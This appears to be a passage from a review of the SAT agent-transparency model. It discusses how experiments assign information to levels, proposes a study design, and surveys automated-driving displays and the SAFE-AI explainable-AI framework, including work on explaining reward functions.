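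The hazard zones helped people explain why the robot's resources were falling, while the motivator icon by itself did not significantly improve comprehension. Comparing these results as two tests of Level 2 means comparing the effects of different information.

### Where uncertainty belongs

The model defines uncertainty as part of Level 3 because it is uncertainty about the agent's projections. But an agent can be uncertain about anything it displays. A robot might have only a rough estimate of its own position (Level 1), no firm identification of a drone it is avoiding (Level 2), and a wide range of possible arrival times (Level 3).

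The squad robot's fullest display showed more than one kind of uncertainty. The half-transparent blocks stood for resources that the robot might use, so they fit the definition. The shaded areas around hazards showed uncertainty about the hazards' current positions, and the hazards themselves were Level 1 information. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues justify placing uncertainty at Level 3 by pointing out that projections depend on factors whose outcomes may not be known precisely. This reason does not cover the shaded areas, because a hazard's current position is not a projection.

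Experimenters have also disagreed about whether uncertainty is part of Level 3 or a step beyond it. The 1+2+3 display included uncertainty in the first IMPACT experiment, but not in the second or in the squad robot experiment.

Bhaskara describes what the 1+2+3 display added in the first IMPACT experiment entirely in terms of uncertainty. If the display added nothing else, its Level 3 information had almost nothing in common with the Level 3 information in the squad robot experiment. These experiments produced two of the best results in favour of Level 3, but neither result confirms the other, because the IMPACT result is probably about uncertainty and the squad robot result is about predictions.

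It would be simpler to treat uncertainty as a property of each item on the display. Each position, reason or forecast could then have a mark showing how sure the agent is of it. The colour-coding that Chen and colleagues recommend for the factors behind a plan already works this way, although they put it at Level 3.

### Reasons on a Level 1 display

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is the most ambiguous. In the squad robot experiment, the Level 1 display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. In the Australian experiments, the simplest display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted arrival time, fuel and the risk of discovery by using taller rows for the scores that counted more.

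The table follows one kind of information, how much each consideration counts in the agent's choice, through several displays.

| Source | What the operator sees | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2014 model | Trade-offs between alternatives | 2 |
| Second squad robot experiment | The strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning | 1 |
| Second squad robot experiment | The top motivator behind the robot's actions | 2 |
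| Second IMPACT experiment | The weights of time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage | 2 |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency* | The weights of arrival time, risk of discovery and fuel | 1 |

Both placements have some support in the model's sources. Rao and Georgeff treat priorities as part of an agent's desires, which would put the weights at Level 1, while Chen and colleagues treat trade-offs as reasoning, which would put them at Level 2. The Australian researchers claim only that their simplest display "broadly" corresponds to Level 1.

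Levels 1 and 2 can be hard to tell apart because goals and reasons form a chain. For example, a robot might turn left to avoid a wet field, avoid the field to save its battery, and save its battery to make the trip back. Saving the battery is both a goal and the reason for avoiding the field. Whether it belongs to Level 1 or Level 2 depends on which step in the chain the designer treats as the action to explain.

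Forecasts are part of the chain as well, since an agent usually chooses a route because it predicts a better result.

When the Level 1 display already includes a reason, it is harder to measure what Level 2 adds. In the squad robot experiment, the researchers compared a display with some information about the robot's reasoning to one with a little more. The lack of a significant gain in comprehension is therefore weak evidence against showing reasons. The problem is smaller in the Recommender experiments, because people could read the weights as percentages on the screen anyway and probably learned little from the taller rows.

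### Separate levels and stacked displays

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call the levels "independent" near the beginning of their 2018 paper and "interrelated" later on. The two words are compatible if "independent" describes how the levels can be displayed and "interrelated" describes their contents. A designer can show a forecast without the reasons behind it, but a new obstruction still changes the agent's forecast.

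The mismatch between the model and the experiments is more serious. Leaving out Level 2 is the obvious way to test the 2014 suggestion that Levels 1 and 3 might be enough for an urgent decision. But all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used cumulative displays, which show Level 3 only together with Levels 1 and 2.

When each display adds a level to the previous one, the display with Level 3 also has the most information. If people do better with it, the cause may be the forecasts themselves, the combination of forecasts and reasons, or the extra time spent looking at the screen. If they do worse, the forecasts may have been useless or the screen too full.

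Later experiments have come closer to separating the levels. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested four displays on 34 ship navigators, varying both the type and the amount of information. This design can separate the effects of type and amount only if some displays differ in type but contain about the same amount of information.

A recommendation with a statement of confidence comes closest to a display with Levels 1 and 3. Such statements had no benefit in the experiment by Pharmer and colleagues. They also did not improve accuracy overall in the 2024 Recommender experiment, where some students saw them on the simplest display.

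These results are weak evidence against the idea that people can do without Level 2. "Somewhat confident" gives very little Level 3 information, whereas the operator in the 2014 example would know what outcome the agent expects, such as water arriving at 13:50 with a 95 percent chance of success, and could weigh it against the alternative. The 2014 claim was also about decisions under time pressure, and the Recommender experiment with a time limit did not include a display with only Levels 1 and 3.

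### How the labels affect comparisons between studies

The age of information has been placed at both Level 2 and Level 3. In the convoy experiments, RoboLeader's fullest message added the age of the report behind its recommendation, and the researchers treated this as additional reasoning at Level 2. In 2014, Chen and colleagues had discussed the age of information at Level 3, using an old weather report as their example.

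In the first convoy experiment, people accepted more bad detours when they saw the age of a report as well as the reason. If the age belongs to Level 3, the experiment compared something close to Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, and all three levels, so the result would be evidence that Level 3 information can do harm. If the age belongs to Level 2, the result only concerns the amount of detail within a level and isn't evidence against adding a level.

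According to Bhaskara, the researchers justified their choice by pointing out that the report's age did not imply any confidence or uncertainty on the agent's part. But this makes the level depend on the wording. "Time of report: 1 hour" would be Level 2, while "this report may be out of date" would be Level 3, even though the agent would base both messages on the same fact.

The contrast between whole levels in IMPACT and extra detail in the convoy therefore holds only if the age of a report is Level 2 information. It is safer to explain the different results by what people had to do with the information, because that explanation doesn't depend on which level the information is assigned to.

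Only some of the researchers covered in Bhaskara's 2017 review had used the SAT model to define their displays, so Bhaskara sorted the displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency. But the "high" category includes predicted outcomes in some studies, uncertainty in another and the age of a report in another. Designers who read that high transparency sometimes makes performance worse therefore can't tell which of these to leave out.

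Skraaning and colleagues are a little unfair to the model for a related reason. They count the 2015 experiments by Wright and others, in which people directed a squad between checkpoints, as tests of the SAT levels, but Bhaskara doesn't include them among the studies that used the model to define their displays. The simplest display coloured each route by the time or energy it would take. That is a forecast and would be out of place at Level 1, but this is a fault only if the researchers were trying to follow the model.

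The charge of inconsistency doesn't depend on that case. The squad robot and IMPACT researchers did use the SAT levels, but they differed on which levels hazards, weights and uncertainty belong to.

### How well the replies work

The 2014 report describes the levels as "simply different aspects" of transparency, and so not a scale, which answers some of the criticism. Aspects can overlap, so listing past performance twice isn't a mistake. An aspect can also add nothing in a particular task without contradicting the model.

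But this reply also weakens some of the evidence for the model, because experiments with stacked displays don't show that each aspect makes a separate contribution. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues themselves call the 1+2+3 display the "highest level of transparency", which suggests a scale.

Another reply is that the content of a display has to fit the task. Van de Merwe and colleagues make this point about transparent automation in general, and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* makes it about designs that use the SAT model. The details clearly do have to fit the task. Someone who supervises a robot on a muddy track needs to know about the ground, while an air traffic controller needs to know about speed and heading.

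This explains why displays contain different information, but not why researchers put the same information at different levels in similar tasks. The second IMPACT experiment and the Recommender experiments both involved choosing between unmanned vehicles or plans for using them. The weights behind the recommendation were at Level 2 in the IMPACT experiment and Level 1 in the Recommender experiments, and nothing about the tasks seems to require this difference.

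The ambiguity probably does little harm to designers, who can use the levels as a checklist and ask what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. A designer who works through those questions is unlikely to forget the hazards just because they fit two levels. The pilots of the 737 MAX would have had a better chance of recognising the fault if they had been able to see that a false sensor reading was triggering MCAS, whether the designer had classified that reading as the system's current state or as its reason for acting.

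The ambiguity matters more for researchers, because they report their results by level. If they report that Level 2 improved decisions, the improvement could have come from displaying hazards, weights, motivators or a line of text. Naming the items that each display added would take almost no effort and would remove much of the confusion.

### A design that would separate the levels

An experiment on choosing between plans could separate the effects of Level 2 and Level 3 by using four displays: Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, Levels 1 and 3, and all three levels. Every display includes Level 1 because people need to see a proposed plan to judge it.

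The first IMPACT experiment shows why the missing display matters. People rejected 55 percent of bad plans with Level 1, 67 percent with 1+2 and 81 percent with 1+2+3. Suppose that people with a 1+3 display would have rejected *x* percent. The extra benefit of having reasons and forecasts together, beyond what each adds alone, would be:

(81 − 67) − (*x* − 55) = 69 − *x*

The existing results are compatible with very different values of *x*:

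| Bad plans rejected with 1+3 | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 55% | Level 3 helps only people who can also see the reasons |
| 69% | Levels 2 and 3 each help, and their benefits add up |
| 81% | Level 3 is enough, and the reasons add nothing to it |

A designer with a small screen could show forecasts without reasons at 81 percent, but doing so would be pointless at 55 percent.

Before building the displays, the researchers would need to settle what belongs to each level. They could write down a rule for sorting items and give it to two people who don't know the hypothesis. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much better the two agree than they would by chance:

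κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If they sorted 30 items and agreed on 24, the observed agreement would be 0.80. If each person used the three levels equally often, chance agreement would be about 0.33, so κ would be about 0.70. That is fairly good, but the researchers would still need to keep the six disputed items from affecting the comparison. They could leave those items out or put them on every display.

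Sorting whole sentences by level would not be enough, because one sentence can contain information from two levels. IMPACT's note that it is "uncertain how fog will affect speed" expresses uncertainty, but it also shows that the agent considered fog and speed, which is Level 2 information. A true 1+3 display would have to replace the note with something like "arrival could be up to ten minutes late". People might still guess some of the agent's reasons from the forecasts, for example by inferring that a short route with a low chance of success must be dangerous. The researchers could check how often this happened by asking them afterwards why the agent made its choice.

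The experiment should separately control for the amount of information. The 1+2 and 1+3 displays should have about the same number of words and symbols, in the same part of the screen. A fifth display could add an equal amount of Level 1 detail that is irrelevant to the decision, such as each vehicle's altitude. If people did as well with the altitudes as with the Level 2 reasons, the content of Level 2 would not explain the improvement. If they did worse than with Level 1 alone, clutter would partly explain poor results with any display.

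Testing whether the benefit of Level 3 depends on Level 2 would take more people than most of the Army's experiments had. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that 73 people, each using both displays, would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Testing for dependence means comparing two differences, and that comparison is noisier than a single difference. If the two differences are equally variable and unrelated, detecting an effect of the same size would take about twice as many people, or roughly 150.

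The agent should also make different kinds of mistakes. In the water delivery example, the operator needed the robot's reasons to spot its mistake about the drone, but could weigh speed against risk without them. People with a 1+3 display should therefore do about as well as people with all three levels when the agent has the wrong priorities, but worse when it has misunderstood a fact they know.

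Half the missions could have a short time limit, since Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that Levels 1 and 3 might be enough when time is short. The reasons given at Level 2 take time to read, so hurrying should reduce the value of the 1+3 display less than that of the full display. If people under the short limit still did worse with the 1+3 display, even on decisions about priorities, the suggestion would be wrong.

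## Use of the model in automated driving

Only a few driving studies name the SAT model as their basis. In one of them, a simulated car had to get around a stopped truck, and people trusted it about as much when its display showed only Levels 1 and 3 as when it showed all three levels. Across these studies, fuller displays sometimes raised trust or helped drivers react faster, but they could also distract people, and the fullest display was never best on every measure.

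### One lane change at three levels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) based the scenario in *The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance* on a real crash. An automated car follows another vehicle along a suburban road at 78 km/h. The vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a truck standing diagonally across the road. In the real crash, the automated car stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck. In the more urgent version of the simulation, the car detects the truck when it is 130 metres, or about six seconds, away and changes lanes.

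| SAT level | What a display might show |
|---|---|
| 1 | The car has detected a stationary truck and is moving into the left lane |
| 2 | The truck blocks this lane, the left lane is clear, and changing lanes is safer than braking hard |
| 3 | The car will pass the truck in six seconds and then return to its lane; it is 95 percent sure that the left lane will stay clear |

The truck could also be classified as Level 2 information, because it is the reason for the lane change. Hazards are therefore as hard to classify in automated driving as on the military displays.

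Many cars on sale already show some Level 1 information. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) describes head-up displays in Chinese electric cars. These displays project information into the driver's view of the road. The simplest show the car and the lane lines. Others add the surrounding traffic, including its turn signals, and some also mark possible conflicts with other road users, which is closer to Level 3.

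### What changes when the operator is a driver or passenger

How much the person needs to know depends on how much of the driving is left to them. With partial automation, the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being prompted. With conditional automation, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. With high automation, the car does all the driving within the conditions it was built for, and the person is effectively a passenger.

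Drivers have little time to read during a takeover. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* describes a takeover as a sequence in which drivers shift their attention, recover their awareness of the situation and decide what to do. A car at 78 km/h travels 43 metres in the two seconds it might take to read a short sentence.

Drivers also get less preparation than the Army's participants did. Someone in a rented car may see its display for the first time on the road. Although drivers choose the destination, the manufacturer decides how the car weighs speed against comfort or distance from other vehicles. A soldier can compare a robot's priorities with the orders for the mission, but most drivers have no such standard for judging a lane change.

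The decision also differs from the one in IMPACT, where the agent proposed a plan and waited for an answer. A car has often started the manoeuvre by the time anyone reads about it, and a driver accepts its choice by doing nothing. A passenger without controls can't override the choice, so calibrated trust mostly affects whether they ride in such a car again.

*Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* reports a 2026 study of 35 people, 12 of whom were blind or visually impaired, in which added sound improved trust, understanding and the experience of the ride. The evidence on situation awareness was weaker, because no two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The study wasn't based on the SAT levels, but a designer could convey all three by voice to passengers who can't see a screen.

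### Levels 1 and 3 without the reasons

Li, Liu and colleagues divided 36 drivers into three groups. Each driver took two simulated drives, in which the car detected a truck either six or twelve seconds away. Before and after the detection, drivers did a simple memory task on the car's central screen, pressing a key whenever a digit repeated. When the car detected the truck, a bird's-eye video replaced the digits. One group saw only the car's current action (Level 1), another also saw what would happen next (Levels 1 and 3), and the third saw all of this and the reason for the action (Levels 1, 2 and 3). Drivers in every group could take control by pressing a button.

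Trust was much higher in the two groups whose displays went beyond Level 1, and almost identical between them. When all 72 trust ratings were ranked from lowest to highest, the average rank was 18.7 with Level 1 alone, 45.2 with Levels 1+3 and 45.6 with Levels 1+2+3. Workload was highest with all three levels, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = .074). People took over in only eight of the 72 drives, too few to compare the displays.

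This weakly supports the 2014 suggestion that Levels 1 and 3 can be enough when time is short. People could see the truck through the windscreen, so they knew the reason without the display. Several participants said they had decided by looking at the road and paid no attention to which information the display provided. Participants also didn't find the six-second version much more urgent than the other one, and urgency had no significant effect on any measure. A better test would use a hazard that the driver can't see, such as a patch of ice.

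People with the fuller displays also looked at the road less and did better on the memory task, which Li, Liu and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the car. But the researchers recorded both measures before and after people saw the display, and the differences between groups did not grow significantly afterwards, so some of them may have existed from the start. They also analysed repeated measurements of one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The trust result is large enough that it would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis, but the results for gaze and the memory task might not.

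The simulated car never made a mistake, and the researchers had told participants that it was very reliable, so more trust was appropriate. But the same display might have raised trust just as much in a car that was about to hit the truck. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that Levels 1 and 3 may improve trust calibration, but their experiment could not test this.

### A coloured light and a written reason

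Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, used the SAT model to design a display that drivers could notice without looking at it directly. A light inside the car gave Level 3 information by showing the automated system's uncertainty. It was green when uncertainty was low, yellow when it was higher and red when it was high. The light was constant for some of the 54 participants, flashed for others, and slowly brightened and dimmed for the rest. Half the groups also received Level 2 information in the form of a short text explaining why the light had turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low".

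Each person went through eight events, including fog, rain, roadworks and faded lane markings. In two of them, the car signalled the driver to take over with only three seconds' notice. In one of these, it had detected a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead in dense fog.

Drivers who saw the written reasons took over faster and kept a larger margin before a possible collision. Both effects were medium-sized (partial η² of about .09, calculated from the reported statistics). But these drivers also swerved more within the lane and rated the automated car as less useful and less acceptable. The reasons did not significantly affect trust or workload. The light's pattern did not affect takeovers, but people reported more workload when the light flashed or "breathed" than when it was constant.

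The faster takeovers are the most useful result for a designer because they suggest that a few words can help even when time is very short. The text appeared when the light turned red, before the request to take over, so drivers could read it while the car was still driving itself. Some took control before the request came. But any extra text might have had this effect by catching their attention. Comparing the reason with a message such as "Be ready to take over" could show whether the reason itself helped.

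The swerving and the lower ratings are less certain. Huang and colleagues seem to have counted some people more than once in their analysis, and the result for swerving was only just significant (p = .047). Every group saw the colours, so the experiment can't show whether information about uncertainty is better than none, and their claim that it validates the SAT model for driving is too strong.

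### A robot on the dashboard

In *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2022), people drove a simulator themselves while an in-vehicle robot spoke to them and showed facial expressions on a small screen. Thirty drivers each did two tasks. In one, the robot announced a phone call from a friend and asked whether to answer it. In the other, it warned them that they were speeding.

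The researchers left out Level 1 instead of Level 2 in the simpler versions. The table shows how much the car's lane position varied and how long people looked at the robot.

| Robot's message | Levels | Variation in lane position | Time looking at robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wang is calling you. Would you like to answer?" | 2+3 | 1.8 cm | 1.7 s |
| The same, after "Ring" | 1+2+3 | 7.7 cm | 3.9 s |
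| "You have exceeded the speed limit. Slow down please" (shortened) | 2+3 | 9.5 cm | 2.4 s |
| The same, with a picture of the speed limit | 2+3 | 15.4 cm | 0.5 s |
| The spoken warning, after "Oops" | 1+2+3 | 15.5 cm | 0.8 s |

People kept their lane best with the simplest version in both tasks. In the phone task, they found the fuller version more pleasant and reported less workload with it, even though they drove less steadily. A designer who relied on workload ratings could therefore have picked the more distracting robot. In the speeding task, the picture of the speed limit increased workload, while "Oops" did not.

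The steering differences were small in absolute terms, at six centimetres in both tasks, and the speeding groups had only ten people each. The study also provides little evidence about Level 1 as the 2014 model defines it. "Ring" and "Oops" make the robot seem more human, but they don't explain its goals or actions. The Level 3 messages were suggestions to the driver, not forecasts. It is safer to conclude that extra sounds and pictures can distract drivers than that Level 1 information is harmful.

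*Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier article from the same laboratory, also describes a phone task with 15 people in each group. Its participants have the same average age and the same split of 25 men and 5 women, so the two articles probably share data and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

None of these experiments directly tested situation awareness, although the SAT model is built on it. Huang and colleagues infer greater awareness of risk partly from skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. A rise can show that a driver was more alert, but not whether the driver understood what the car was doing.

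### Driving studies with a different basis

Other driving studies cite the SAT model without using it to design their displays. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, based their messages on Lyons's transparency model instead. Thirty people heard a robot announce events and ask them to take over. The robot gave both the "what" and the "why" in one drive, but only the "what" in the other unless the driver asked for more.

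The robot was always accurate for half the participants, while for the rest, one in three pieces of information it gave was inaccurate. People with the accurate robot took over faster. They found the robot that waited for questions more natural to talk to, but everyone used it second, so practice may have helped. Compliance is harder to judge, because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues included two studies of automated cars, one based on Lyons's model. Participants in both studies only watched the car drive, so neither study could show whether a better display leads to better takeovers.

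Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, sorted explanations into perception, comprehension and projection, but their framework came from explainable AI. People trusted the car most with explanations at the comprehension level, though these also took the most mental effort. In Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *From Black Box to Transparency*, 29 people rated a detailed view of the car's intentions and reasoning as 28.5 percent more useful than no view. Their pupils were also 15.3 percent smaller, which the researchers interpret as less mental effort. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, so a brighter screen could produce the same result.

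These studies give some support to showing drivers reasons as well as actions, but they can't settle which SAT levels a car needs.

The form of the display can matter as much as its content. Zhou and colleagues tested three head-up displays with 18 young drivers and found that a detailed picture of the surrounding traffic seemed to reduce awareness. Markings placed directly on the road scene worked better, especially in complex traffic. Takeovers were also slower with the detailed picture than with the markings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09).

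### When the car misses a hazard

The most informative recent experiment on drivers who must supervise a car starts from Endsley's theory rather than the SAT model. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied "silent failures", in which a car misses a hazard and gives no warning. Their 48 participants each faced six of these failures in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle.

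The researchers used augmented reality, which places graphics over the driver's view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the pedestrian had no box, or the green line ran through them. The display gave drivers a chance to spot the mistake without an alarm.

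Showing what the car had detected raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness the most, while showing its planned path raised their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. Drivers who have to catch the car's mistakes may therefore benefit more from seeing what it has detected than from seeing its planned path.

The increase in trust may not be a good result, because the car failed in all six test events. Drivers may have trusted it too much, or they may have trusted it more because the display helped them anticipate its failures, which would be reasonable. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

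Reasons could be especially misleading in a silent failure. If the car has failed to detect the pedestrian, its stated reason for continuing might be that the road is clear, which would match its data but be wrong. The driver can check Level 1 information against the road, but a confidently stated reason may lead them not to look.

### How the results compare with the military experiments

The driving experiments based on SAT most resemble the first two squad robot experiments, because the agent's reliability never varied and nobody had to reject a bad manoeuvre. The first IMPACT experiment is therefore still better evidence that a fuller display can help people catch an agent's mistakes.

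In the IMPACT experiment, uncertainty information came with better decisions and higher trust, but its effects in cars have been mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised drivers' awareness and trust in one study. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw uncertainty as abstract bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. The second result may be better for safety, since drivers should trust a car less when its uncertainty is high.

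The same article reports that showing a car's own planned path increased trust in an earlier experiment, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. At a busy junction, a display could need to show a dozen predicted paths alongside the single planned one.

A short reason seems useful in both fields. It helped convoy operators reject bad detours and helped drivers take over faster in fog. But the operators had time to compare the reason with what they already knew, while the drivers mainly needed to be ready to act.

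### From the simulator to the road

A simulated crash doesn't hurt anyone, so people may leave a simulated car in control when they would intervene on a real road. To spare drivers the distress of a simulated crash, Taylor and colleagues programmed their car to avoid obstacles when they ignored a request to take over. Trusting the car too much therefore had no consequences.

Takeovers are also much more frequent in experiments. If a real car requested one every 1,000 kilometres, someone who drove 10,000 kilometres a year would get about one every five weeks. Huang and colleagues' participants got two in a single session and had just practised. Short experiments can't show whether a light that seems striking in a first session would go unnoticed after months of safe driving or become easier to understand.

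The participants don't represent all drivers. Those in Huang and colleagues' study were mostly students, with an average of two years' driving experience. Older or less confident drivers may need more time to read a display.

Online studies can include more people, but their participants don't have to drive. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a large online study, trust in an automated vehicle depended on both the situation and the amount of information on its interface. This helps explain what people think they want, but doesn't predict whether they would brake in time. DLR (2025), Germany's aerospace research centre, found that transparency can increase passengers' trust and acceptance without making an interface harder to use. It says the results still need testing in simulators or real environments.

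Some researchers have tested displays in real vehicles. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* cites work in which showing what a car had detected and where it planned to go made its interface more useful and pleasant. These improvements benefit passengers, but they don't show that drivers would avoid more crashes. Manufacturers could test this by randomly assigning different versions of a display to drivers of the same car model, then comparing how often they braked hard, took over too late or took over when the car was handling the situation safely.

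## Use of the model in explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to help people understand what AI systems do and why. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) adapts Endsley's three levels for this purpose, much as the SAT model does for agent transparency. The framework covers any AI system, including one that only labels photographs. SAT Level 2 calls for the agent's reasons, which assumes that the agent has reasons a designer can display. This assumption hardly mattered for the Army's robots, but it matters when the levels are applied more widely, because a neural network may contain nothing that a designer could simply copy onto a screen as its reasons.

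### Starting from what the user needs to know

Many XAI methods start from what researchers can extract from a system. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the original and uses it to estimate which features mattered most for a particular input. If a system labels a dog as a wolf, LIME might show that the snow in the background mattered more than the animal.

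That would help a programmer find the fault, but a park ranger deciding whether to close a trail may need to know how often the system misclassifies dogs as wolves.

Sanneman and Shah start with the person's task. They use Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, in which designers list the person's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs at each level of situation awareness. The designers choose an explanation method only after this analysis.

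They call the SAT model "agent-centric" because it specifies which facts about the agent to share. This is a little harsh, since Chen and colleagues also considered what operators need. But the procedures differ. A designer who follows the SAT model could produce one display of an agent's goals, reasons and forecasts, while a designer who starts from a task analysis could produce different displays for two people who work with the same agent.

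Designers may also favor a different AI system if they judge it together with its user rather than alone. Suppose one medical system reads 95 percent of scans correctly, but the doctor using it catches only 10 percent of its errors. A second, more understandable system reads 92 percent correctly, and the doctor catches 60 percent of its errors. If the doctor never overrules a correct reading, the doctor and the first system together get 95.5 percent of scans right, compared with 96.8 percent for the doctor and the second system. Sanneman and Shah consider this combined performance the main goal of XAI.

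### Three similar levels with different contents

An imaginary rover looking for water on another planet illustrates the framework. An engineer monitors the rover's health, and a scientist monitors its study of the rocks.

| Level | Question | For the engineer | For the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | What did the system do or decide? | Battery level and planned path | The image of a rock and the rover's classification of it |
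| 2, comprehension | Why? | Battery use along the path; ground the rover can't cross | The features behind the classification, such as colour |
| 3, projection | What will it do next, or in a different situation? | How far it can go on the remaining charge | How it would classify the rock in different light |

The levels, the task analysis and the proposed test come from Endsley. The SAT model had already applied the levels to information about an agent, and both frameworks place an agent's actions at Level 1 and its constraints at Level 2.

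Sanneman and Shah move goals from Level 1 of the SAT model to Level 2 because a goal can explain an action. They also put an agent's beliefs at Level 1, as inputs to its decision. For a belief-desire-intention agent, these changes almost reverse the SAT model's arrangement, which has desires at Level 1 and beliefs at Level 2. A researcher who reports that "Level 2 explanations" helped people should therefore say which framework the label comes from.

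SAFE-AI's most useful addition to SAT is the inclusion of counterfactuals at Level 3, which describe what the system would do if something were different. In the water delivery example, a SAT display would show the robot's predicted arrival time of 13:50. A counterfactual could add that the robot would have taken the short route if the deadline had been 13:45. The operator would then know how close the decision was and what would change it.

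Sanneman and Shah also sort existing XAI methods into the levels. A system's output, such as the label "wolf", is Level 1. Saliency maps and LIME are Level 2, as is much of the research in the field. Level 3 includes methods that predict when a system will fail, and a method that identifies important situations and shows what the agent does in each. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts the framework to self-driving cars, mostly at Levels 1 and 2.

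Some methods are hard to assign to a single level. A plan counts as Level 1 when a planning program produces it but as Level 3 when an agent is already carrying it out, so the same drawing of a route could change levels when the robot starts to move.

### Testing an explanation by pausing the task

People may like an explanation that taught them nothing, so Sanneman and Shah recommend testing what they know with SAGAT-style questions. They would ask the rover's engineer:

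- What is the current battery level? (Level 1)
- How much power does the rover need to reach the next location? (Level 2)
- Does it have enough battery to get there and do its scientific work? (Level 3)

The second question is also about the future, so it could belong to Level 3. The test would still be useful if developers reported the answers to each question separately.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, ran this kind of test in the video game Minecraft. They used Endsley's levels of situation awareness, so the results are evidence about explanations rather than about the SAT model itself. In the first study, 48 people watched a simulated robot and a human player work together. Each person saw three versions, each lasting about ten minutes and pausing every two minutes for questions. One version gave no explanation,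 another stated the robot's current decision in a short phrase, and the third showed a decision tree, a branching diagram of the conditions the robot checked and the action that followed from each.

Both explanations improved comprehension, but only the tree significantly improved people's predictions compared with no explanation. Neither helped people perceive the current situation, probably because they could already see both players' screens.

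The tree's unused branches helped people predict the robot's behavior by showing what it would do in other circumstances, even though the tree contained no forecast. A designer using the SAT model would probably classify the tree as Level 2 reasoning, so here information from one level supports awareness at another.

In the second study, 30 people built a house of 89 objects with the robot, which could gather materials but not build. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations. They were also slower when the robot displayed its estimate of what the human was doing as well as how it chose its own actions.

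Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already predict what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it only took time away from building. That is plausible, but they defined the two groups after noticing two clusters in the building times, and both groups were small. Someone should repeat the experiment with groups defined in advance. Participants overall rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations, so their opinions were again a poor guide to their performance.

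People might benefit more from a detailed explanation before or after the task. An expert, for example, could study the decision tree in training and then play without it on the screen. The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming, chaired by Endsley, distinguishes transparency, meaning information that helps people follow a system in real time, from explainability, meaning information about why the system acted as it did. In a 2023 paper, Endsley links real-time transparency mainly to situation awareness and explanations mainly to mental models, people's lasting understanding of how a system works. By this distinction, the SAT model is mostly a guide to transparency.

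*Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a webinar summary, also divides what teammates need to know about into the task, the agent and the teamwork. The 2014 SAT model mostly covers the agent, and the 2018 revision added some aspects of teamwork.

### How much of an agent's goals to explain

Sanneman and Shah's own experiments deal with explaining reward functions. A reward function gives a score to each situation or action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Explaining the function is especially important when the agent has inferred it from a person's behaviour, because the person needs to check that the agent learned the right goal. In SAFE-AI, an explanation of the reward function is Level 2 information.

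*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), also by Sanneman and Shah, compares several types of explanation. People understood less and reported more workload when the reward function had more features. Giving them the reward information directly worked well throughout, but giving them all or nearly all of it came with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective and came with a lower workload in complicated cases.

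*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses automatically generated abstractions to measure this trade-off. In one task, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and people had to find the most rewarding route. The explanation was a map that grouped the squares into one to eight coloured regions.

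More regions let a map show more detail, but people have more to take in. The "information bottleneck" method chooses the groups by maximising

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the square, Y is its reward and Z is its group on the map. I(Y;Z) is how much the groups reveal about the rewards, and I(X;Z) is the map's complexity, both in bits. A map with one colour has a complexity of 0 bits, and a map with eight equally common colours has 3. A larger β favours simpler maps.

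The researchers also measured distortion, the average squared error of the best possible predictions of the rewards from the map. If two squares worth 0.2 and 0.6 are in the same group, the best guess for both is 0.4, and the squared error for each is 0.04. In some maps, the researchers grouped squares by column instead of reward so they could compare maps with similar complexity but different distortion.

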